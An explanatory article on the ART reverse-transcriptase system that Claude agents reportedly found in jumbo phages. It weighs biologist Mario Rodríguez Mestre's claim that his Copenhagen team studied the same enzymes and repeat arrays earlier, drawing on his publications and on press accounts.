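# Mario Rodríguez Mestre's earlier research on the ART phage enzymes and the question of priority

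## What are the ART enzymes, and what did Anthropic announce?

ART (array-associated reverse transcriptase) is a family of enzymes from viruses that infect bacteria. The AI company Anthropic named the family on 23 September 2026, when it announced that agents running its model Claude had found a second gene and a long row of repeated DNA, both previously unnoticed, next to the gene for such an enzyme. What the enzyme, the second gene and the repeated DNA do together is unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, has since objected that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 but had not published the work. Biologists already knew of the enzyme itself, so the strength of his objection depends a good deal on which part of ART was supposed to be new.

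### Phages, reverse transcriptases and RNA that never becomes protein

A bacteriophage (phage) is a virus that infects bacteria. It gets its DNA into a cell, and the cell's machinery then reads the phage's genes and builds more phages. ART was found in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, usually defined as more than 200,000 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA. Genomes that large have room for many genes that nobody has explained. Iyer, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Jumbo Phages*, compared 224 jumbo phages and concluded that they fall into three broad groups and evolved from smaller phages several separate times.

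Cells normally copy a gene's DNA into RNA, then translate the RNA into protein. A reverse transcriptase (RT) reverses the first step, making DNA from an RNA template. David Baltimore and Howard Temin found the first RTs in retroviruses, and biologists have since described dozens more families, according to *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase*. *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes* (Sharifi and Ye, 2021) lists bacterial RTs that help mobile stretches of DNA copy themselves to new places and others that introduce mutations into particular genes. Some help CRISPR systems record fragments of viral sequence, and some belong to abortive infection systems, in which an infected cell kills itself before the phage can spread.

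Some bacterial RTs have evolved to serve the cell, and most of those with a known function protect it against phages. Many others have no known function. They belong to a large and varied collection that specialists named the Unknown Group (UG), also commonly called UG/Abi because the first members studied in the laboratory were abortive infection (Abi) proteins. The function of an RT in a phage is harder to explain, because a defence against phages is of no obvious use to a phage, except perhaps against its rivals.

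An RT needs RNA to copy, and in bacteria that RNA often comes from DNA near the RT's own gene. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues behind Anthropic's announcement, starts from the observation that a bacterial RT often works with a partner protein and with non-coding RNAs from the same stretch of DNA. The cell uses a non-coding RNA (ncRNA) directly, without translating it into protein.

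A defence system called DRT2 shows how important such a neighbour can be. It consists of a single gene, for an RT, and a stretch of DNA just before it that produces an ncRNA. Wilkinson, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Phage-triggered reverse transcription assembles a toxic repetitive gene from a non-coding RNA*, showed that the RT binds this RNA. When a phage infects the cell, the RT copies part of the RNA into DNA, reaches the end of the template, jumps back to the start and copies it again. This produces a long strand of repeats of the same sequence. *Recent Advances in the Molecular Mechanisms of Bacterial Anti‐Phage Defence Systems* cites measurements of up to 40 repeats. Joined end to end, the repeats form a start signal and a readable gene that the cell did not have before. The cell makes a toxic protein from that gene and shuts down, which stops the phage.

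Cataloguing the RT of DRT2 would not by itself have revealed any of this. Most of the explanation came from the RNA beside the enzyme, so it's reasonable to treat an unnoticed array beside an already catalogued enzyme as a finding in its own right.

ART is compared with CRISPR because of how its DNA is laid out. Many bacteria carry a row of short, near-identical DNA repeats, separated by different snippets of sequence that typically come from phages that attacked the cell or its ancestors. The cell copies the whole row into RNA and cuts the RNA into short pieces. Each piece then guides a Cas protein to DNA with a matching sequence, and in the best-known systems the protein cuts that DNA. Changing the guide changes the target, so biologists call such systems programmable, and this is why CRISPR became a tool for editing genes. Anthropic's post announcing ART, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme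 system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), mentions near the top that biologists first came across CRISPR as an unexplained repeat in bacterial DNA. So when a row of repeats is found beside an enzyme that handles RNA, one natural guess is that the row encodes guides that direct the enzyme to its targets. Nobody has yet confirmed that guess for ART.

### The three parts of ART

An ART system has an RT gene, a partner gene beside it whose function is unknown, and an array, meaning a row of similar DNA units one after another. Suppose that a phage has an array of five units. Its ART region would then look roughly like this (the order and spacing of the parts are schematic):

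```
phage DNA --[  RT gene  ]--[ partner gene ]--[unit 1][unit 2][unit 3][unit 4][unit 5]--
                  |               |              |       |       |       |       |
               enzyme          protein          RNA     RNA     RNA     RNA     RNA
                             (job unknown)
```

During an infection, the bacterial cell would make a protein from each of the two genes. It would make only RNA from the array, as a set of separate short molecules that are similar but not identical.

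Each unit is about 200 nucleotides (letters) long. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), which draws largely on the preprint, gives 3 to 21 repeats per array, so an array would be about 600 to 4,200 letters long.

ART arrays resemble CRISPR arrays but differ in two ways. The repeats in a CRISPR array are usually around 30 letters long, much shorter than an ART unit, and none of the ART arrays has the *cas* genes that normally lie close to a CRISPR array. ART also differs from DRT2 in that its repeats are part of the phage's genome from the beginning, whereas the repeated DNA in DRT2 doesn't exist until the enzyme makes it.

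### How the search ran

Yoon and his co-authors, all at Anthropic, argued that conventional computer searches of DNA databases can miss unusual features. Such a search starts from a known system, retrieves its relatives and sorts them by features listed in advance, so it misses anything not on the list. A human expert reading the raw sequence might notice it, but the databases now hold billions of protein sequences and double in size about every four years, so no expert can read them all. Yoon and his colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could do that reading, and they chose RTs as the test case.

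The agents ran on a model called Claude Mythos 5 and had one instruction, to find new RT systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, or groups of similar sequences. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it, and the agents added tasks as they went. They found about 200,000 clusters of RTs. They also examined the DNA beside the RT genes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, since a protein whose gene is often next to the gene for the same enzyme may well work with that enzyme. They filed 19 reports for people to review. According to Constantin, the whole campaign ran for 21.5 hours without human input.

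ART came from a side investigation, in which one agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual RT and wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared the arrangement with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Yoon and colleagues base this account on the session transcripts. They also trace the behaviour to particular internal signals in Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

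Most readers met the search in rounder numbers, such as those in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Set against the preprint's figures, most of which Constantin reported, they hold up well:

| Quantity | Rounded figure in the press | Figure in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude agents | about 950 | 949 agent sessions |
| Running time | 21 hours | 21.5 hours |
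| Text processed | 210 million tokens | 215.6 million tokens |
| Database | "large" | 1.9 billion protein clusters |
| RTs collected | more than 200,000 | about 200,000 clusters |
| Candidates | 3,500 systems | 3,564 partner families |
| Selected for closer study | 20 | 19 reports |

The rounding is harmless, but some of the units also changed. The preprint's 949 is a count of sessions, not necessarily of agents working at the same time. Each session used about 227,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) on average. The 200,000 are clusters, each of which may contain many enzymes. Newspapers rounded this number in both directions. The Express Tribune reported "more than" 200,000, while 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gave nearly 200,000.

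"3,500 candidate systems" is the least precise paraphrase. The agents scored families of proteins that might be partners of an RT, which are not themselves biological systems. The difference between 19 and 20 also looks like rounding.

### What the laboratory work found

Claude's work was limited to the computer analysis and the hypotheses. Anthropic's human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. They found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, so the repeats are not inert DNA that happens to lie near an RT gene.

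Further evidence comes from data that were already public, on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNAs from the array made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA, which is a lot for DNA that codes for no protein. Making that much RNA uses energy and raw material, so the RNAs probably do something for the phage, though the data don't show what. In their abstract, Yoon and colleagues describe the arrays as highly expressed and say that the RNAs appear as discrete units during the infection, which is one reason they suspect that the enzyme works with a repertoire of different RNAs. The signal was in published data before Claude's search, and anyone who had looked beside this particular RT could have found it.

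Constantin notes that Anthropic has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it acts on the array's RNAs. Nor does anyone know what those RNAs recognise, if anything, or what the partner protein does. The RNAs could be guides, as in CRISPR, or templates that the enzyme copies, as in DRT2. If they are templates, the comparison with CRISPR would be rather misleading. The enzyme and the RNAs could also have separate functions and merely lie side by side, although their repeated appearance together is evidence against that.

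Any use in gene editing is therefore a long way off. The Express Tribune reported that Anthropic was cautious about this, and 张 likewise warned readers not to infer an editing ability from the layout. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also worked on the DRT2 study, read the preprint and called the link between RTs and repeat arrays "genuinely intriguing". He thought it deserved further investigation, but the function is still unknown.

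### What Anthropic called new

Anthropic's announcement claims less novelty than its headline suggests. Manney (2026), in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, quoted the relevant sentence of the post on the day it appeared. Anthropic says that the underlying RT, from a jumbo phage, "had been identified in previous studies", but that Claude "appears to be the first to notice the system's defining features". It names two: the array of non-coding DNA and an "accessory protein of unknown function", which is encoded by the partner gene.

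Anthropic claimed that Claude was the first to see what sits beside the enzyme and to treat the parts as one system, but it did not claim to have found the enzyme. The preprint's abstract is a little bolder and calls ART "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs". The two statements are consistent if earlier researchers had catalogued at least one of these enzymes but nobody had yet grouped them into a family by their array and partner gene. The team probably meant this, but someone who read only the abstract could easily think the enzymes themselves were new to science.

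The post also claims that biologists have seen ART's combination of features in only "a handful of other systems", and that every one of those is programmable. This resemblance is a reason to study ART, but it would still hold if ART turned out not to be programmable. The post further claims that Claude made the discovery "autonomously", with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. Reuters described Claude's role more modestly in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026).

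Anthropic released the post and the preprint (a paper made public before peer review) on its own website on Wednesday 23 September 2026. The preprint reportedly went up on bioRxiv, the server where biologists usually post such papers, on 11 October. Anthropic last modified the announcement's web page on 28 October, but the page had acknowledged earlier studies before Mestre objected. The acknowledgement is in Manney's copy, which dates from the first day, and the Reuters story of 24 September already mentioned that the RT was known.

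The hedge in "appears to be the first" also matters. The agent searched the literature before it filed its report. That search could have found a published description of the array, had there been one, but not an unpublished result in the files of a laboratory in Copenhagen.

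## What had Mestre already published on bacterial reverse transcriptases?

Before September 2026, Mestre had published two first-author surveys of bacterial RTs that specialists still use to classify these enzymes, one from 2020 on a type of RT system called the retron and one from 2022 on the UG/Abi group. He wrote both with colleagues in Spain, before his first listed papers with the Copenhagen group. A search found no published description of ART by Mestre or that group. An ART enzyme could still be among the sequences behind the 2022 survey, in which case its sequence was already known even though the system was not.

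### From Granada to Copenhagen

Consorcio Madroño, a group of universities in the Madrid region, lists seven articles by Mestre from 2018 to 2022 under the Autonomous University of Madrid. Nicolás Toro, Francisco Martínez-Abarca and Alejandro González-Delgado co-wrote all seven. Toro and Martínez-Abarca work at the Estación Experimental del Zaidín in Granada, an institute of Spain's national research council, so most of this early work seems to have been done in Granada. Mestre wrote his later papers with different co-authors.

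| Date | Subject | Setting, judging by the co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Origin of the RTs that accompany type III CRISPR systems | Granada |
| July 2019 | Several separate origins of CRISPR-linked RTs | Granada |
| September 2019 | RTs in type VI-A CRISPR systems | Granada |
| November 2019 | An RT that helps a CRISPR system store fragments of RNA | Granada |
| December 2020 | Retrons and the genes beside them | Granada |
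| November 2021 | Review of bacterial RTs | Granada |
| June 2022 | The UG/Abi RTs | Granada, Madrid and MIT |
| 2024 | CRISPR systems in conflicts between plasmids | Copenhagen and other groups |
| October 2024 | Review of ncRNAs in bacterial immunity | Copenhagen and other groups |
| 2025 | Modified nucleotides as immune signals | Copenhagen and other groups |
| October 2025 | An unusual retron (preprint) | Copenhagen and other groups |

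The first four papers are more relevant to ART than their titles suggest. In some CRISPR systems, an RT is fused to Cas1, the protein that helps insert new snippets into the row of repeats. The RT lets the system record RNA by first copying it into DNA. So from 2018 onwards, Mestre was working on RTs whose genes lie close to an array of repeated DNA, and he would presumably have been interested to see such an array beside a phage RT. That makes his account of the later work more plausible, but it doesn't show that he saw the ART array, or when.

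Of the seven Spanish papers, only the last has an obvious link to Copenhagen. One of its ten authors, Shiraz Shah, had been publishing since 2020 with Rafael Pinilla-Redondo, who now leads the Copenhagen group. Two others, Linyi Alex Gao and Feng Zhang, are the link to MIT. Zhang had therefore worked with Mestre on RTs four years before he commented on Anthropic's preprint in 2026, but this doesn't mean he knew about the Copenhagen team's unpublished results.

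It is harder to say when Mestre moved to Copenhagen. Consorcio Madroño names him as a team member on a Spanish project about bacterial DNA polymerases that ran from September 2022 to August 2025. The University of Copenhagen's *PhD defence* notice is undated, but Mestre's Bluesky profile, where the latest visible post is from October 2025, described him as still working on his PhD there. A Danish PhD normally takes three years, so he probably enrolled in late 2022 or later. The objection to Anthropic's claim reported in Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the team's study of the same structures to 2022. He may have joined that study as a new doctoral student, or as a collaborator before he enrolled. Shah co-wrote the 2022 paper, which is some reason to think that Mestre already had contacts in Copenhagen by then.

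### Inferring function from neighbouring genes

Bacterial genes that work together often lie side by side. The cell can then copy them into a single RNA and make their proteins at the same time, and if the DNA moves into another bacterium, the whole set can move together. A biologist can therefore make a reasonable guess about an unknown enzyme from the genes around it. A survey of this kind goes roughly as follows:

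1. **Collect the enzymes.** Biologists start from RTs that they already know, build a statistical profile of the positions that hardly vary among them, and search protein databases for anything that fits the profile.
2. **Remove near-duplicates.** Databases hold thousands of almost identical genomes from a few much-studied species. One representative replaces each cluster of near-identical enzymes.
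3. **Build a family tree.** A program lines up the sequences, position by position, and infers from the differences which enzymes share a more recent ancestor. A well-separated branch becomes a candidate family.
4. **Examine the neighbourhood.** For each enzyme, the biologists take the genes within a fixed distance, sort them into groups of similar genes, and count how often each group recurs across the branch.
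5. **Infer a function.** If the neighbours are often toxins or known defence genes, the enzyme probably belongs to a defence system. If they are genes that move DNA around, it probably belongs to a mobile element.

An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose a branch has 200 RTs, and the same unknown gene lies beside 150 of them. If this gene appears in only 2% of comparable stretches of DNA elsewhere, we would expect about four cases by chance, so the association looks overwhelming. But suppose 140 of the 150 come from nearly identical strains of one species. Those strains inherited the arrangement from one ancestor, so they should count as one case. That leaves 11 cases out of 61, with about one expected by chance. The association is probably still real, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

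The method is good at finding partner genes but rather poor at finding something like the ART array, because step 4 counts genes, meaning stretches of DNA that encode proteins, and the array encodes none. A survey could record the gene next to the RT and miss the repeats. Biologists usually find non-coding RNA by comparing DNA between species to identify stretches that stay similar although they encode no protein, or by sequencing the RNA that living cells produce.

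Mestre, González-Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic prediction of genes functionally associated with bacterial retrons*, applied this kind of analysis to retrons. The core of a retron is an RT and an ncRNA. The RT copies part of the ncRNA into a single strand of DNA, which forms a hybrid molecule with the RNA. The cell accumulates many copies of this hybrid, and for years nobody knew why bacteria made it. According to *Landscape of retron diversity across the SPIRE microbial metagenome resource* (2026), experiments eventually showed that many retrons sense a phage infection and respond by releasing a toxin or killing the cell.

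That response requires a third component, usually a protein whose gene lies nearby. Mestre and his co-authors set out to catalogue these components, and sorted retrons into 13 types, some with variants, according to this additional module. The 2026 survey still uses those 13 types as its framework. It traces them to a curated set of 1,928 reference sequences and describes the classification as combining the RT family tree, the form of the ncRNA and the accessory proteins. The retron work therefore covered more than protein-coding genes, which makes it a closer precedent for ART than a list of enzymes would be. A retron and an ART system both have an RT, a source of ncRNA and, in most cases, another protein, but the ART array produces a set of similar RNAs.

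### Forty-two families in three classes

Two years later, *UG/Abi* (Mestre, Gao and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the RTs left in the Unknown Group, together with their abortive infection relatives. Biologists had already shown that several of these enzymes protect bacteria against phages and had named them defence-associated reverse transcriptases (DRTs). The survey raised the number of UG/Abi groups to 42. The team predicted that most of these groups had a functional link with at least one other gene or protein domain (a section of a protein with its own function). Most also had links to defence, mobile DNA or both.

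The team then tested some of these predictions in the laboratory and showed that four new groups protect bacteria against phages. This was an important check on the method, because a gene's neighbours can only suggest its function. The roles of most of the 42 groups remain predictions, at least in this paper.

The 42 groups fall into three classes. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coding RNA mediates the defense-associated reverse transcriptase (DRT) anti-phage oligomerization transition*, summarise the scheme:

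- **Class 1** enzymes have HEAT-like repeats attached to the RT. These are repeated folds in the protein and have nothing to do with repeated DNA. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* places the abortive infection proteins AbiK, AbiA and AbiP2 here.
- **Class 2** enzymes consist of a single RT domain.
- **Class 3** enzymes commonly come with a nitrilase or a phosphohydrolase domain. A nitrilase breaks certain carbon–nitrogen bonds and a phosphohydrolase removes phosphate groups, and neither is a usual part of a phage defence.

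Han and colleagues, citing the 2022 survey, note that most UG/Abi systems lack a non-coding RNA (ncRNA) component and usually lie among other defence genes. They name only a few that have one: DRT2 (family UG2), DRT3 (which combines UG3 and UG8) and DRT9 (UG28).

Mestre shares the credit for this work with others. In *Semirandom DNA adducts regulate a filamentous defense-associated reverse transcriptase*, Neville, Johnson and colleagues (2026) credit "several research teams" with discovering dozens of UG/Abi families, and cite the 2022 paper specifically for the three classes. Their family tree uses an earlier set of 31 families, coloured by Mestre's classes.

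### What later experiments added

The scheme helped experimenters choose which enzymes to test, and several teams have since used it. Wilkinson and colleagues, who worked out how DRT2 copies its RNA into a toxic gene, described the UG systems as at least 42 families, most of them uncharacterised.

Han and colleagues found that the DRT9 enzyme from *E. coli* makes DNA that doesn't match the system's 188-nucleotide RNA. DRT9 had looked as if it should work like DRT2, because the two share an ancestor and both consist of an RT and an ncRNA. When they disabled the enzyme's active site or deleted the RNA, the bacteria lost their protection against a phage called T5, which would fit the DRT2 mechanism. But when they sequenced the DNA that the purified enzyme made, it was rich in long runs of the letter A, and the enzyme made DNA only when they supplied the building block for A.

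The RNA therefore has some other role in DRT9. Han and colleagues determined the structure of the complex and found that the RNA wraps around the enzyme and helps to join four copies of it. When the building blocks of DNA are present, the complex rearranges into a group of six and becomes active. Changing one letter of the RNA, at a point where it links two halves of the complex, stopped DNA synthesis and removed the protection. Another team also found that DRT9 defends the cell with DNA made of one repeated letter (*Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, 2025).

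DRT2 and DRT9 are close relatives with the same layout, but DRT2 copies its RNA while DRT9 uses its RNA as a scaffold. The classification correctly marked both as defence systems with an important RNA, but it could not have revealed this difference. The same caution applies to ART, whose array RNAs might help to assemble the enzyme rather than serve as guides or templates.

DRT3 has two RTs, which belong to different families in Mestre's scheme. *Coordinated RNA- and protein-templated synthesis of double-stranded DNA* describes how they work together to make double-stranded DNA, with RNA as one template and protein as the other. Biologists had long assumed that a cell needs a nucleic acid to specify a DNA sequence, so the family tree pointed to a mechanism that nobody would have predicted from the neighbouring genes.

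In class 3, Neville and colleagues examined DRT1, a single large protein with an RT at one end and a nitrilase at the other. Changing the active site of either part abolished the protection against phages. The purified enzyme made DNA without a template, even when an enzyme that destroys RNA was present. The Spanish group has also continued this work without Mestre. In *A UG5 reverse transcriptase-nitrilase antiviral module confers phage immunity* (2026), Sánchez-Nieto, Martínez-Abarca and colleagues showed that a UG5 system protects *Sinorhizobium meliloti*, a bacterium that lives in symbiosis with plants, against phages from the soil around the plants' roots.

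Bacteria use all of these systems to defend themselves. RTs that phages carry in their own genomes are a different problem, and the 2022 survey has only one prominent result on them. Mestre and colleagues found one of their systems in new families of human gut viruses that infect Bacteroidetes and Firmicutes, two large groups of bacteria. So he and his co-authors were already looking at RTs in phages by 2022.

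### Is ART in the 2022 data?

The public RNA data on the ART array come from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, which belongs to the Firmicutes. This is only a weak link between ART and those gut viruses, because the Firmicutes include thousands of species and a virus from the human gut need not be a jumbo phage. It is still a good reason to look more closely at the 2022 data.

A survey of this kind produces a paper about families of enzymes and, usually, supplementary files with the individual sequences. An enzyme can be in those files without any of the authors having studied it individually. Sharifi and Ye, for example, ran their software on all the bacterial genomes then available, found at least one putative RT in 8,244 of 20,036 complete genomes and in 118,841 of 262,497 drafts, and put the whole collection online. Nobody would say that they had thereby discovered every system later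 found beside one of those enzymes.

For each part of ART, a listing and a description would look quite different:

| Part of ART | Listed in a dataset | Described as part of a system |
|---|---|---|
| RT | Its database number appears in a sequence file | The paper treats it as a family, or as a distinct member of one |
| Phages | Their names appear as the source of a sequence | The paper reports that this RT occurs in jumbo phages |
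| Partner gene | It appears in a table of neighbouring genes | The paper reports that it recurs beside this RT |
| Array | The database number leads to a genome that contains it | The paper reports the repeats, or the RNAs that they produce |

The two sides differ most in the last row. The array isn't a protein, so a list of proteins can't include it. At best, a reader can use the list to find the right genome and look beside the gene, as Claude did.

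In the abstract of the 2022 paper, Mestre and colleagues mention neither jumbo phages nor an array of repeated DNA. An abstract has room only for the main results, so this doesn't settle whether an ART enzyme, its phages or the partner gene appear in the full text or the supplementary files.

There are two reasons to doubt that the survey describes ART as a system. It appeared in June 2022, and Mestre's side dates the start of its work on these structures to the same year, which leaves little time for results to reach the survey. Also, ncRNAs were rare among the UG/Abi systems, so an RT beside a whole row of them would have been an obvious highlight if the researchers had noticed it, unless they were saving it for a separate paper. Neither reason applies to the enzyme's sequence alone, which could easily have been in the files without attracting attention.

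Anyone with the sequences could test this fairly quickly, first by comparing the protein sequence of an ART enzyme with every sequence in the supplementary files. A near-identical match would show that the enzyme was in the dataset, but a distant one would show only that a relative was there. Relatives can behave very differently, as do the RTs of DRT2 and DRT9, which are about 30% similar. The next step would be to find the match's family and read what the authors had reported about its neighbours.

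If nothing matched, the result would be harder to interpret. Surveys discard near-duplicates and may leave out small or awkward branches, so the team could have seen an enzyme that isn't in the final files. ART may also fall outside the UG/Abi group. Its layout doesn't show whether it does, because membership depends on the sequence of the RT.

Anthropic has already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the underlying RT, so finding that enzyme in a list from 2022 would only add detail to the acknowledgement. A published account of the partner gene would contradict part of what Anthropic presented as new, and a published account of the array would contradict the most important part.

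### Papers, preprints and a thesis after 2022

ART might also have appeared in Mestre's later publications. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the Copenhagen team's claim that Claude's finding matched its own work. If that work was several years old, some of it could have been published.

The publication list on the University of Copenhagen's *Phage Biology & Bacterial Immunity* page runs to 2025 and includes three papers that Mestre co-wrote. None of the titles on the list mentions reverse transcriptases. The closest in subject is the review of ncRNAs in bacterial immunity, which he wrote with David Mayo-Muñoz, Pinilla-Redondo and another colleague. A review mostly summarises what is already public, so a team with an unpublished system would have little reason to reveal it there. The group also published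 a *Nature* paper in 2023, without Mestre, on phages that use small RNAs to block CRISPR. That paper shows the group had experience with phage RNAs, but it does not amount to a description of ART.

The list doesn't include everything Mestre published. It omits an October 2025 preprint, *Reverse transcribed ssDNA derepresses translation of a retron antiviral protein* (Zhang, Rojas-Montero and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the seventh of 13 authors, alongside Pinilla-Redondo and his old Granada colleague González-Delgado. In the retrons known until then, the RT makes DNA that accumulates in healthy cells and keeps a toxin in check. The team found a type that makes the DNA only after a phage has infected the cell, and the DNA then allows the cell to produce the toxin. This is new work on RTs from the Copenhagen period, but it concerns a bacterial defence and one of the 13 retron types that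 Mestre had defined in 2020.

Martinez (2023), a master's student supervised by Søren Johannes Sørensen and Pinilla-Redondo, tested retrons and some new defence systems against phages in the Copenhagen microbiology section. Several of them protected bacteria through abortive infection. The section was therefore already doing laboratory work on retrons in 2023, but a student project on bacterial defences isn't evidence about the phage enzymes.

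Hoodini, a program for comparing the genes around any protein, is available online under the name "pentamorfico", which Mestre also uses on Bluesky. It automates much of the neighbourhood analysis that his surveys depended on. The examples on its page include CRISPR systems, a collection of 106 *E. coli* phages and the unusual retrons of the 2025 preprint, but not ART. The visible part of Mestre's Bluesky page runs from November 2024 to October 2025 and contains only his reposts of other people. These include the announcement of the telomerase study and a preprint about retrons from soil and water, but nothing about an RT with a repeat array.

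A single search for Copenhagen preprints on phage RTs up to September 2026 returned the retron preprint and nothing on ART. The search did not cover conference talks or posters. This gap matters because biologists often present unpublished results at meetings, and a poster may leave no public trace except a title in the programme.

Mestre's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Genomics and Interactive Visualization of Prokaryotic Antiviral Defense Systems*, may be the most promising document. Biology theses often include chapters that have not yet appeared as papers, and one on phage RTs could fit this subject, though nothing in the title points to one specifically. Sørensen and Pinilla-Redondo supervised the work. The assessment committee consisted of Xu Peng, Kai Blin and Eugene Koonin, a prominent evolutionary biologist who has helped to classify CRISPR systems. If the thesis describes the ART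 enzymes or their RNAs, its date would show whether that account preceded Anthropic's announcement. According to the university's notice, readers can ask Pinilla-Redondo for a copy.

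## What do Mestre and his colleagues say they found, and what record of it exists?

Mestre says his team first came across the ART enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022 and knew about the repeats more than a year before he spoke to the press in September 2026. The team had published none of this by mid-October 2026, so the evidence for it is mainly his own statements. Records that could support his account seem to exist, including analyses, dissertation drafts and a doctoral thesis, but nobody outside the team has publicly compared any of them with ART.

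### From an enzyme to "the same finding"

Mestre's account appeared on 27 September, four days after Anthropic's announcement, in a New York Times story by Carl Zimmer that The Irish Times reprinted the next day. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) summarises the story, saying that Mestre and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years, first encountered them in jumbo phages in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons". Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, also summarised the Times story, in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, and added that the four years of work covered "related molecules" too, presumably the RNAs.

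The nickname looks like a pun on "jumbo phage" and "retron". If so, the team may already have suspected that RNA was involved when they chose it, because every retron includes an ncRNA. But that is a guess from one word, and it isn't clear when the team coined the name.

Mestre gave a separate and much less precise date for the repeats. He told the Times, "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", which means by about September 2025. That could mean 2022 or the summer of 2025, but a date after 2022 is somewhat more likely, because someone who had seen the repeats in 2022 would have had good reason to say so. Even September 2025 is before Anthropic formed the research group behind ART, in the spring of 2026.

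Over the next three weeks, Mestre described the overlap more specifically. CNN covered the dispute on 8 October in Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern* (2026), Mestre told CNN that his work described the same viral signatures. He rejected the idea that two groups had merely studied similar proteins, saying, "It is essentially the same finding." On 16 October he told Anadolu that ART matches the system his team calls jumbotrons, and that the two sides have the same genes in the same viruses. The newspaper Sabah ran that interview as *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026).

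That last statement is his most useful, because it is easy to check. Genes and phage genomes in public databases have permanent identifiers called accession numbers. If the Copenhagen team listed the numbers of its jumbotrons, anyone could compare them with Anthropic's ART sequences in an afternoon. A match would show that both sides had the same enzymes, but not who noticed the array first. It also wouldn't be very surprising, since two surveys of RTs that draw on the same public genomes should find many of the same genes.

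Mestre has claimed less than some headlines about him suggest. Sabah put "stolen scientific discovery" in its headline, in quotation marks, and wrote in its summary that he had implied Claude copied his research. In the interview itself, he said he could not tell whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished work. He told CNN much the same, and according to Recul he does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took anything. He disputes the phrase "autonomous discovery" most firmly. He told Anadolu that the agents had a narrow problem to solve and a dataset that experts had computed beforehand, so he would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude had reached it without help from his work.

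### "Described by him in 2022"

One report seems to give Mestre a much stronger case. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, a story for the Spanish news site elDiario.es, Martínez Ron (2026) writes that Mestre "described" the system in 2022. Biologists usually say that someone has described a species or a gene family when that person has published an account of it, so a reader could conclude that a paper on ART had been available for four years and that Anthropic had missed it.

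The team has almost certainly not published its findings. Bot Mutiny and Anadolu both say it hasn't, citing the Times. Mestre himself spoke to Anadolu of unpublished work, and on 16 October, more than two weeks after the elDiario.es story, the agency still described the findings as not yet public. Naming a published paper would also have rebutted Anthropic's statement that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", but Mestre hasn't named one.

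The summary above the elDiario.es story also makes little sense on the other reading. It continues with the complaint that he shared the data with Anthropic's tool, which would be odd if anyone could already have read the data in a journal.

So "described" most likely refers to a private analysis, or loosely means that he first encountered the enzymes that year. It could be literally true only in the limited sense that the sequences used for his June 2022 survey may include an ART enzyme.

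Journalists give different accounts of what happened in 2022. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Times story says the team came across the enzymes that year, elDiario.es says Mestre described the system that year, and Perfil says researchers had been studying "those same structures" since then. Only the first account includes any detail about what happened. It also claims the least, and is the safest to rely on until someone produces a document.

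### Which parts of ART he says he saw

Anthropic concedes that earlier studies had identified the RT, and claims the array and the partner gene as Claude's observations. So it matters a good deal which parts Mestre is talking about, and he is clearer about some of them than others:

| Part of ART | What Mestre says | Earliest date he gives |
|---|---|---|
| RT | His team studied the same enzymes | 2022 |
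| Viruses | The enzymes occur in jumbo phages, and in the same viruses as Anthropic's | 2022 for jumbo phages |
| Array | His team knew about the repeats | By about September 2025 |
| RNAs | His team studied "related molecules", presumably these | Some time in the four years |
| Partner gene | Nothing specific, though it may be among "the same genes" | None |
| The parts as one system | ART matches what his team calls jumbotrons | None |
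| Function | Nothing | None |
| Laboratory experiments | Nothing | None |

Only the row for the array conflicts with Anthropic's claim. If the team knew about the repeats in September 2025, Claude was not the first to notice them, and Anthropic's "appears to be the first" is true only of the published literature. But Mestre doesn't say how long the repeats are, how many phages have them or whether he recognised them as a regular feature of this enzyme family. His statement that the team was aware of them would be true whether they had noticed odd repeats beside one RT or traced them through the whole family.

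Mestre doesn't mention a partner gene or an accessory protein in any of the quoted remarks. This is surprising because his published surveys looked for exactly this kind of neighbouring gene, so he probably did see it. But "the same genes" could equally mean the same RT gene in each of several viruses.

The team could also have known that the repeats exist without knowing that the phage makes RNA from them. It could have learned about the RNA from its own experiment or from the public data on the *Staphylococcus* phage, or predicted it from the sequence. These routes would take different amounts of work, and each would give the team a different claim to the part of ART that Anthropic's scientists tested in the laboratory.

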